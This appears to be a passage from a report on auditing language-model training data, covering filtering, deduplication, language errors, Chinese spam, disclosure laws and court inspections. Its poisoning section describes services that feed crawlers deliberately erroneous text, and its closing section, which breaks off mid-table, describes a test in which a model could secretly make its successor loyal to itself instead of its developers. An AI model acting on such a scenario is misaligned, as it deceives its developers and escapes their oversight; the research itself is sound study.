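A company that hosts its own model can filter its training data in a way that hinders scientists less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and giving trusted users access to a separate library of dual-use documents, which the model could draw on in its answers. The same ability to use supplied text is a weakness when an attacker has the weights. Scientists and attackers alike can give an open-weight model papers or pay to train it further.

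A second-stage review of flagged documents seems well worth the small extra effort. The *Deep Ignorance* models scored about the same on the proxy tests whether the filter removed every document the word list had flagged or a classifier spared some of them. Better labels would allow narrower filters, but only up to a point. In describing GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

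## Low-quality text: duplicates, spam and machine-made pages

Developers remove far more text for poor quality than for danger. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest biology filter removed 8.42% of their corpus, while heuristic rules and language identification removed 85% of the documents crawled for Olmo 3. But people use "quality" to mean at least five things: that a text is fluent, informative or in the right language, that a person wrote it, or that training on it raises a model's test scores.

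### When the meanings come apart

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a machine-made news story about a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros. The English is fluent, but the Fort Worth Astros don't exist. The Slovak page farm is in the right language, but most of its pages are junk. By contrast, a forum post full of spelling mistakes may have the only instructions for repairing an old boiler.

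A quality classifier can confuse these properties. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to predict the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*) tested how much the score depends on style by having another model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from failing the filter to passing it. Rewriting probably also removed some clutter, so part of the increase may reflect a real improvement in the pages.

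The original ratings also seem too high. Human raters scored 100 documents 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. But the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Other classifiers, such as DCLM's, learn to distinguish a set of good examples from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this type gives a document the score

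score = *g* ÷ (*g* + *w*),

where *g* is how common such documents are among the good examples and *w* is how common they are on the web. Suppose that encyclopedia articles make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while physics exercises make up 1% of the good examples and 0.01% of the web. An article scores 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, and an exercise scores 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. A strict filter would keep the exercises and drop the articles, although articles are twenty times as common among the good examples.

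Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-v2. Scores on a school science test generally rose as the filter became stricter. For all but one of the sets of text chosen as examples of good quality, however, the models got better at predicting that text only up to a point, then got worse. Filtering can therefore raise test scores without making a corpus more like the examples.

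They propose a different definition, under which text is cleaner if a model trained on it predicts messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself. Their artificial mixtures of clean and dirty documents passed this test, but the text the classifiers selected did not.

### Exact copies

A duplicate can be fluent, informative and written by a person, so auditors look for duplicates separately. To find exact copies, software computes a hash of each document and looks for hashes that occur more than once. Elazar and colleagues did this for all ten of their corpora, and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were duplicates. That count includes every copy of a repeated text, even the one that a developer would keep. Their counts for two of the corpora show how much difference this makes:

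| Corpus | Documents with an exact copy | Different texts among them | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 139 million (66%) | 64.6 million | 74 million (35%) |
| LAION-2B-en | 1.25 billion (54%) | 342 million | 908 million (39%) |

The Pile's developers repeated some sources on purpose because they considered them especially valuable. In other corpora, the most common duplicates are usually text of little value. OSCAR has 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, and a million of LAION's captions consist only of the words "Front Cover". C4 has no exact duplicates because its developers removed them.

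### Near copies

A new date or advertisement on a page changes its hash completely. To find near copies, developers usually estimate the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of word sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. FineWeb uses sequences of five words, but two are enough for a small example:

- **A:** the shop opens at nine on weekdays
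- **B:** the shop opens at ten on weekdays

Each sentence has six two-word sequences. The two sentences share four and have eight distinct ones in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5.

MinHash estimates this without comparing the full lists. It uses a hash function to give each sequence a number that looks random, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. It then repeats this with other hash functions. Here are two of them:

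| Sequence | Found in | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shop | A and B | 52 | 70 |
| shop opens | A and B | 17 | 12 |
| opens at | A and B | 88 | 45 |
| on weekdays | A and B | 40 | 93 |
| at nine | A | 9 | 31 |
| nine on | A | 61 | 58 |
| at ten | B | 34 | 27 |
| ten on | B | 73 | 80 |

With the first function, the smallest number is 9 for A and 17 for B, so they don't match. With the second, it is 12 for both, so they do. Each of the eight sequences is equally likely to get the smallest number overall, and the documents match only when one of the four shared sequences gets it. The probability of a match is therefore 4 ÷ 8, the same as the Jaccard similarity. With FineWeb's 112 functions, A and B would match on about 56.

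Sorting these values into groups means the software doesn't have to compare every pair of documents, but it misses some near copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports using eight groups of eight values to look for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. This finds only 77% of pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.8, while FineWeb's 14 groups would find 92%.

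Jaccard similarity also misses a short text inside a long one. If a poem with 500 sequences appears in an anthology with 50,000, their similarity is only 1%. After removing near copies from the Polish corpus, its developers checked 2,944 sampled documents for this kind of overlap. The training text contained at least half the content of 180 of them, or 6%.

Deduplication can also remove too much. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes joining matching pairs into clusters and keeping one document per cluster. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C are less alike. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a further check that compares the order of tokens in suspected copies. The model's developers skip this check for some very long or repetitive documents and accept that they will delete some text by mistake.

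The number of copies is also a clue to quality, because people tend to copy pages they find useful. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues kept one document per cluster of duplicates and recorded how many copies it had. They then repeated documents from cluster sizes that had done well under their quality filters, which generally improved the trained models. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) also gives more weight to documents with more copies in its Portuguese corpus, but limits the weight of very large clusters because these are probably spam or boilerplate.

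### Odd document lengths

Pages made from the same template are often near copies with exactly the same length, so auditors can also use length to find them. Elazar and colleagues plotted the number of documents of each length, which should give a smooth curve, and looked for spikes.

In C4, some spikes in document length came from a site for looking up the owners of phone numbers. Each page has a different phone number with the same number of digits, so the pages are equally long. Other spikes came from snippets of JavaScript and from pages that rearrange the same keywords to attract search engines.

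A spike in document lengths can have causes other than spam. Nearly 1% of The Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because someone had cut a collection of mathematics exercises into pieces of that size. An auditor therefore has to read a few documents from each spike to find its cause.

### Text in the wrong language

In the best-known audit of multilingual text, *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 corpora from five large datasets. Each corpus covered one language or language pair. They recruited 51 volunteers, who usually read 100 random lines from each corpus and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In the datasets of translated sentences, the volunteers also marked wrong translations.

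In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half of the lines were acceptable, and 15 had no acceptable line. By the rule of three, a corpus with no acceptable line in a sample of 100 could still have up to 3% acceptable text, but it would be of little use. Most of the 87 were collections of translations, where a line could fail because the two sentences did not match. Of the 99 corpora in mC4 and OSCAR, which contain ordinary text, 20 were below half.

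Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda. Developers had probably missed these problems because they judged the datasets mainly by the largest languages. Averaged over the audited languages, 72% of mC4's lines were correct, but weighting each language by its size raised this to 93%. The eight largest languages make up 63% of mC4's lines, and their text was nearly all correct.

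The researchers concentrated on the smallest languages, so the audited languages were not a random sample. The results still show that an auditor can learn a lot from 100 lines, sometimes without knowing the language. On one dataset, volunteers who didn't speak the language agreed with proficient speakers about whether a line was correct 79% of the time.

Automatic cleaning worked less well. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a better language classifier to the worst corpora in that dataset, the median share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed 77.5% of the good text. For Lingala, a language spoken in Central Africa, it left only about 3,000 sentences.

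### An AI agent audits Slovak

FineWeb2 covers over a thousand languages, so finding volunteers for all of them would be difficult. Šuppa and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do most of the auditing of FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents.

The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, could run unlimited counts over the documents' metadata, such as web addresses and language scores, but could read at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions were to find systematic defects, but they didn't name any or mention Czech, the language most easily confused with Slovak. In the first run, the agent noticed the two hosting services, counted their pages, read a sample and wrote a rule to select them, having read 162 documents in total by that point.

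Three runs produced seven different rules. A native speaker then labelled sampled documents without knowing which rule had selected them:

| What the rule selects | Share of corpus | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|
| Page farm on two free hosting services | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam (three overlapping rules) | 0.39%, 0.36%, 0.20% | 16 of 19, 10 of 12, 20 of 20 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
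| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Supposed machine translations | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 2 of 25 |

A rule was validated if at least half of the text it selected was defective, and six of the seven rules met that threshold. The rule for Czech labelled as Slovak barely met it, and its true defect rate could be anywhere from 31% to 74%. The rule for supposed machine translations did no better than random selection.

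Even a single native speaker had trouble defining quality. Partway through, the researchers clarified that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists only to place links or keywords. The annotator had already labelled 117 of the 255 documents, and reviewed those labels without judging the documents again.

The page farm has 1.4 million documents and made up 38.7% of the Slovak text from one crawl in 2023. FineWeb2's filters missed it because its pages look clearly Slovak and are not near copies of one another. Stricter filters of the same kind would have increased the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. When Šuppa and colleagues raised the required language score, allowed fewer copies and required three other language detectors to agree, 86.6% of the farm still passed but only 52.0% of the other documents did.

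Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84. The finished rules checked the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds because they use only metadata that others had already computed. Having the same model label every document would cost roughly $12,000 to $90,000.

However, a simpler method did slightly better. The researchers gave the same model 300 documents chosen in advance, with no tools, and asked it to propose rules:

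| Method | Documents read | Rules validated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, first run | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| Agent, second run | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, third run | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |
| Random documents | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Documents with low language scores | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Documents on which language detectors disagree | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Documents with many near copies | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |

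The best method was to read the documents that FineWeb2's language classifier was least sure about. Reading a random sample also revealed the page farm, as expected, since 300 random documents should include about 16 from the farm. The simpler methods also led to a small group of adult pages and an advertising widget that the agent missed. Only the agent's rules for adult spam were validated, but listing the documents with the most swear words would have led to the same pages.

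The agent did measure how common each defect was and explain why the filters had missed it, whereas researchers using the other methods had to do this themselves. With one language and so few runs, the difference between three and four rules is weak evidence that either approach is better. The number of defects that every method missed is unknown.

### Spam in Chinese corpora

Spam phrases change quickly, so a fixed word list soon becomes out of date. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, from August 2026, describes a method called Sampled-BPE that finds the phrases in the corpus itself:

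1. **Sample.** The software reads a continuous block of text from the corpus.
2. **Learn frequent tokens.** Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to build a language model's vocabulary, starts with small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. For example, it can merge 在线 ("online") and 观看 ("watch") into 在线观看 ("watch online"). A slogan repeated on thousands of pages can thus become a single token.
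3. **Categorise.** The software searches the web for each token, and a language model uses the results to label it as normal, adult, gambling, gaming, online video or anomalous. The search helps with slang such as 老司机, literally "old driver", which can mean someone who shares adult material.
4. **Total.** The software adds up how often the tokens in each category occur.

The model correctly classified 97.3% of the tokens in a test set labelled by experts. With the relative error of about 4% mentioned earlier, a true share of 20% would typically be estimated at between about 19% and 21%. This error measures the difference between the sample and a full scan by the same method, so it excludes mistakes the method makes on both.

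The published percentages are easy to misread because they cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Most common Chinese words have one or two characters, so the calculation excludes much ordinary prose but keeps long spam phrases. Suppose 950 of a corpus's 1,000 tokens have fewer than three characters. If 40 of the other 50 are spam, the calculated pollution rate is 80%, although those tokens make up only 4% of the corpus.

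These are the results for the Chinese parts of 11 corpora:

| Corpus | Polluted share of long tokens | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38% | adult, 76.10% |
| mC4 | 25.41% | gambling, 23.17% |
| HPLT | 4.95% | adult, 1.95% |
| CulturaX | 3.36% | gambling, 2.45% |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35% | anomalous, 1.73% |
| ROOTS | 2.02% | anomalous, 1.79% |
| WanJuan, MAP-CC, SkyPile, CCI3 and WuDao | 0.50% to 0.75% | anomalous, 0.31% to 0.42% |

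"Polluted" covers everything outside the normal category, including the name of a popular mobile game and the phrase "watch online", which legitimate sites also use. This matters little for OSCAR, where most of the total is adult content, but it makes the small differences between the cleanest corpora hard to interpret.

Cleaning seems to reduce pollution a great deal. CulturaX combines text from mC4 and OSCAR, the two most polluted corpora, but has a much lower pollution rate than either. This comparison is imperfect because the audit covered only 71 gigabytes of mC4. ChineseWebText allows a better one because its developers also published a subset with high quality scores. The subset's pollution rate is 0.50%, compared with 2.35% for the full corpus.

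The same method gives these figures for raw Chinese text from Common Crawl:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollution | 35.35% | 61.87% | 62.90% | 34.83% | 38.01% | 79.52% |
| Adult content | 24.73% | 54.53% | 55.86% | 28.01% | 30.53% | 68.72% |

Mislabelled tokens probably don't explain these swings, because randomly changing 2.68% of the labels moved the totals by at most 1.55 points. But each figure comes from a single February crawl, and a few large networks of adult sites could raise it sharply. The data therefore show heavy pollution in Chinese web text, but not a steady increase.

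Of the 106,671 polluted tokens found in the 11 corpora, 96% occurred in only one, so a blocklist made from one corpus would miss most of the spam in another. The method also doesn't work well for English, where BPE mostly finds single words such as "casino", because spam phrases usually consist of several words separated by spaces.

### Text planted to spoil crawls

Some website owners who object to AI training serve crawlers machine-made text on purpose. A tarpit traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. A poisoning service gives crawlers text or code that looks normal but contains deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, and a poisoning service called Poison Fountain.

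Three researchers checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found errors in 68% of them, such as false claims, misused software functions and broken logic. The study then put the output of all three tools through copies of well-known filtering pipelines. This table shows the share of documents that passed:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
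| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary crawled pages, partly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. DCLM's filters removed almost all of it, but they also removed nearly 99% of the pages from FineWeb, so the result doesn't show that they can detect false statements. Most of the poisoned text that the pipelines removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, but real technical documentation failed the same rule even more often.

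Filters for code were no better at detecting errors. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code documents checked, 66.5% contained errors before filtering and 65.2% did afterwards. However, the code would reach a corpus like StarCoder2's only if someone first uploaded it to a public repository.

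Small changes in format affected whether pages passed the filters much more than meaning did. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a third tarpit, originally made by a blogger, and 91.9% of its nonsense pages passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

Little of this text seems to have reached training corpora so far. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that ran such tools; a typical monthly crawl contains more than two billion pages. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so the count is weak evidence about other websites that use them. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 pages from the Nepenthes site. The researchers searched the FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of these pages, whose nonsense the language filter had given an English score of 0.985.

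Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this text, so their study does not show what harm it would do. They tested whether six language models could find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves.

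## Who can inspect the data a model was trained on

Researchers could audit C4, FineWeb and LAION-5B because anyone could download them. The companies behind most widely used models keep their training data private, so outsiders usually have to rely on a form the company filled in or on the behaviour of the finished model. The few outsiders who see the data are mostly lawyers representing people or organisations that are suing the company.

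### Degrees of access

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models and maintains a searchable index of it. Anyone can look up a sentence in OLMo 2's training data within seconds, or download the files and run a classifier over them, so outsiders can repeat an entire audit. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the 2022 multilingual model BLOOM, was more cautious and asked researchers to accept an ethical charter before downloading parts of its corpus, ROOTS.

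Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data. Anyone can download Google's Gemma 4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but neither company has released the text its model was trained on. Google has published a written summary of Gemma 4's training data. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tally kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists no summary for any Kimi model.

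| Access | Example | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus public, with an index | OLMo 2 | Whether a text is there, how common a kind of content is, where it came from |
| Corpus open to approved researchers | BLOOM | The same, but fewer people can check the results |
| Inspection under the developer's control | OpenAI's models, for opposing lawyers | Mainly whether particular works are there |
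| Written summary only | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemma 4 | Rough size and broad types of source |
| No data, and no summary found | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Only what the model's vocabulary and output suggest |

Secrecy about models also limits what an audit of a public dataset can establish. The DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, had 2.2 million downloads when Hong and colleagues wrote their audit. CommonPool's creators meant it for research, but the licence on their list of links allows commercial use, and some people who reported technical problems said they were downloading it for a company. Outsiders can't tell which commercial models, if any, were trained on the résumés and faces in it.

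### The European form

Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open source. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

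The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers every stage of training:

| Type of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text | Whether it totals under 1 billion, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
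| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market |

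Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. No developer has to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources. The AI Office will check the form but not whether a developer used a particular work. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a given site.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave any public dataset below 300 billion tokens unnamed. That would include The Pile, which has 286 billion tokens and contains pirated books.

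The list of domains covers only sites that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a newspaper whose articles reached a model through it might not be on the list, even if the developer filled the list in perfectly.

### What the first summaries reveal

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, including those for Apertus and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The larger companies seem to have waited for enforcement. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab now lists 80 summaries, and 46 models that it believes need one but for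 which it could find none.

Two recent examples are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026):

| The form asks for | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, without a link or dates | Common Crawl, without a link or dates, and unnamed datasets from sites such as GitHub |
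| Most relevant domain names | Types of site, such as "legal and government resources" | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model, such as "large language models" |
| Steps taken to remove illegal content | Measures that "may include" hash-matching and classifiers | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

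Neither company names any domain it crawled, although the form calls for a list and suggests attaching it as a file. The Commission's notice partly excuses this omission because it also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". But an ending like .com rules out almost no sites. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the sites it crawled.

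The same assessment criticizes developers for naming Common Crawl without specifying which crawls they used. Crawl dates would let a site's owner check whether the crawler had captured a page, but not whether the page remained after filtering.

Some of OpenAI's answers are odd. It says its crawler, GPTBot, collected data from about March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI didn't exist until 2015. Either some of the data came from someone else's crawl or the date is wrong. Asked whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other", an option that isn't on the Commission's form.

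The summaries do give a few details. OpenAI discloses that it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. Anthropic reports that some of its text came from physical texts it had acquired, which is consistent with the book scanning revealed in court.

Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 questions for grading the summaries. Under this scheme, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus an A and an A+. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much an outsider can learn. An image model called Bria 3.2 got an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, about which developers have to disclose very little on the form. In the original study, one researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores with the first, so the grades don't come from two independent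 judgements.

Even with an excellent summary, an auditor can't answer most audit questions, because the form doesn't cover how much toxic, personal or hazardous text the data contains. The auditor can still use the summary to find public datasets to inspect.

In late August 2026, the AI Office made its first formal demands for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks. These companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes options for stronger duties in a consultation that closed on November 3, including independent audits and a rebuttable presumption that developers used protected content.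 The Commission has not said which options it prefers.

### California's AB 2013

California Civil Code section 3111, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, such as the datasets' sources or owners, their size and when the developer first used them. The law applies to systems released to the public since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

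Some of the questions are more direct than the European ones, including whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. The answer to both is yes for almost any web corpus, so a reader learns little from the answers.

California's legislature considered requiring a description of each dataset but amended the bill, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. A developer could plausibly publish only generalities and claim to have complied.

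Elon Musk's company xAI challenged even this requirement in a lawsuit filed in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it would affect trade secrets, as Weld (2026) reports in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*. The case continues, with an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

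### Inspection under court order

A copyright lawsuit can give an outsider much closer access to the data. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand and restrict how the recipients use the evidence.

In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Their representatives could view the data on a secured computer without internet access at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

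The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* searched for their articles on virtual machines that OpenAI controlled, and had spent more than 150 hours on this by November 2024. OpenAI's engineers then erased search results from one machine. The engineers recovered most of the files, but the newspapers complained that without the original folder structure and file names they could no longer tell where their articles had been used. The newspapers didn't accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested.

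Access to training data through a lawsuit suits a plaintiff looking for specific works, but a privacy researcher who isn't suing can't use it. What the lawyers find stays confidential unless it appears in a public filing or ruling. Findings that do become public can be more informative than any summary so far. For example, Meta's downloads of pirate libraries are public knowledge largely because authors sued.

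### Clues from outside

Outsiders without access to the training data can look for traces of it in the model, for example in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which companies often publish even when they keep the weights secret. If byte-pair encoding has made a long phrase into a single token, the phrase was probably common in the text used to build the vocabulary. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* recounts that after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers found that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, pornography, gambling or scams.

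The order in which a tokenizer merged its pairs is another clue, because it always merges the most frequent pair next. Suppose that pair X occurs 5 times per thousand characters in English and once in code, while pair Y occurs once in English and 4 times in code. If the tokenizer merged X first, X was at least as common as Y in its training text. If that text was a mixture of English and code, with *e* as the share of English, then

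5*e* + (1 − *e*) ≥ *e* + 4(1 − *e*),

so English made up at least 3/7 of it, or 43%. In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues combined many such constraints and estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

Both methods reveal the data used to build the tokenizer, but a developer may clean or change the mixture before training the model. The spam tokens therefore show that OpenAI collected a lot of Chinese spam, but not how much of it OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

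Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular document. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the document, because models tend to predict text from their training data better than other text. For pretraining data, this difference is usually tiny. The document may have appeared only once among billions, and many documents outside the training data are also easy to predict because they consist of stock phrases or quote well-known pages.

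Michael Duan and colleagues tested five of these methods in 2024 on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes came from comparing documents written before and after a model's cutoff date, which a method can tell apart just by recognising newer topics.

A small statistical difference is of little use to an author who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular book. Suppose a test flags 12% of the documents a model trained on and 10% of the others. If the model trained on half of the documents being checked, a flagged document has only a 55% chance of being in the training data.

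Extraction gives stronger evidence when it works. Researchers prompt a model until it reproduces a long passage it is very unlikely to have composed by chance. Hong and colleagues cite work that recovered memorised text from ChatGPT, including personal information, and near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Researchers have to check that the model isn't looking the passage up online. Even then, the passage may have come from a quotation or a pirated copy instead of the original. If extraction fails, the text may still have been in the corpus, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

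### Arguments for keeping data closed

The trade-secret argument has some merit, since the choice and filtering of data strongly affect a model's quality. But neither law requires a developer to publish its filters or its exact data mixture. A list of crawled domains would help competitors somewhat, though they can already crawl most of the same sites.

Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose their training data. Authors learned that their books were in Books3 partly because The Pile's developers had documented their sources. The risk of a lawsuit is a weak argument against disclosure in general, since the European summaries are explicitly meant to help people enforce their rights. But unless the rules bind both, a developer that discloses its data runs a greater legal risk than one that conceals it, even if their conduct is otherwise the same.

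The hardest objection to answer seems to be that an index helps people find private or dangerous text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal, copyrighted and toxic material easier to find. LAION-5B once had a public search tool, which its creators presented as a way for people to find their own images and ask for their removal. One person found their medical records in the dataset, and a LAION developer replied that the website hosting them was responsible. Hong and colleagues point out that strangers could use the same tool to gather information about someone.

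A developer can reduce this risk by allowing searches but not downloads. BigScience built a search tool for the ROOTS corpus that shows short excerpts and hides the personal details it detects. Keeping excerpts short slows copying. If each search shows 80 tokens centred on the match, a user who searches for the end of each excerpt gains about 40 new tokens per search, so copying a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 2,500 searches. But short excerpts don't protect someone whose name and illness appear in the same sentence, because a single search can reveal both.

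An auditor could estimate prevalence, which searches can't measure, by sending the developer a classifier to run and receiving only the totals and a random sample to check. The auditor would have to trust that the developer ran it on the real training data. If the developer had published hashes of its data files at the time of training, the auditor could check that the files were unchanged, but not that the model was trained only on them.

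For the most sensitive material, a better option is to give full access to a few vetted auditors, much as child-protection organisations already handle abuse images. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditors, who would need to be free to publish their totals and methods. Otherwise the public would have to trust another summary it can't check.

### The people an audit needs

Access is of little use without people who can work with the data. An audit needs engineers because even sampling can require a powerful machine. The machine used to test the Chinese sampling method had 96 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory. An audit also needs a statistician to design the sample and interpret the flag rate.

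Native speakers can recognize meanings that aren't in a dictionary. The Chinese phrase 威尼斯人 literally means "Venetian", but on spam pages it usually advertises gambling, after the casino resort of that name. Similarly, a virologist might notice the one hazardous detail in an ordinary-looking methods section.

Audits that raise legal questions should involve lawyers from the start. The CommonPool audit had six authors, two of them at a law school, and privacy law helped determine what the team searched for. Lawyers and other specialists can study a public corpus separately and check one another's results, but a team given restricted access to a company's data must include every specialist it needs.

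## What a clean audit result does not show

Suppose an auditor gets full access to a corpus, assembles the right team, searches for hazardous biology and finds none. The developer might then argue that a model trained on this corpus is safe in that respect. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The auditor looked for the right things.
2. The detector would have caught them.
3. The developer trained the model on the text that the auditor examined.
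4. Content too rare to find is too rare to matter.
5. Harm comes from single documents that look harmful.

The first three can fail for fairly ordinary reasons. The evidence against the other two is mostly recent, and more surprising.

### Categories nobody thought of

Auditors search for things someone has already named, such as slurs, phone numbers or pathogens. Toxicity and privacy audits have no category for text about AI, such as stories about murderous robots and research papers on models that deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves.

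The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself instead of to its developers. This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer, meaning the one that goes against what the developers want:

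| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
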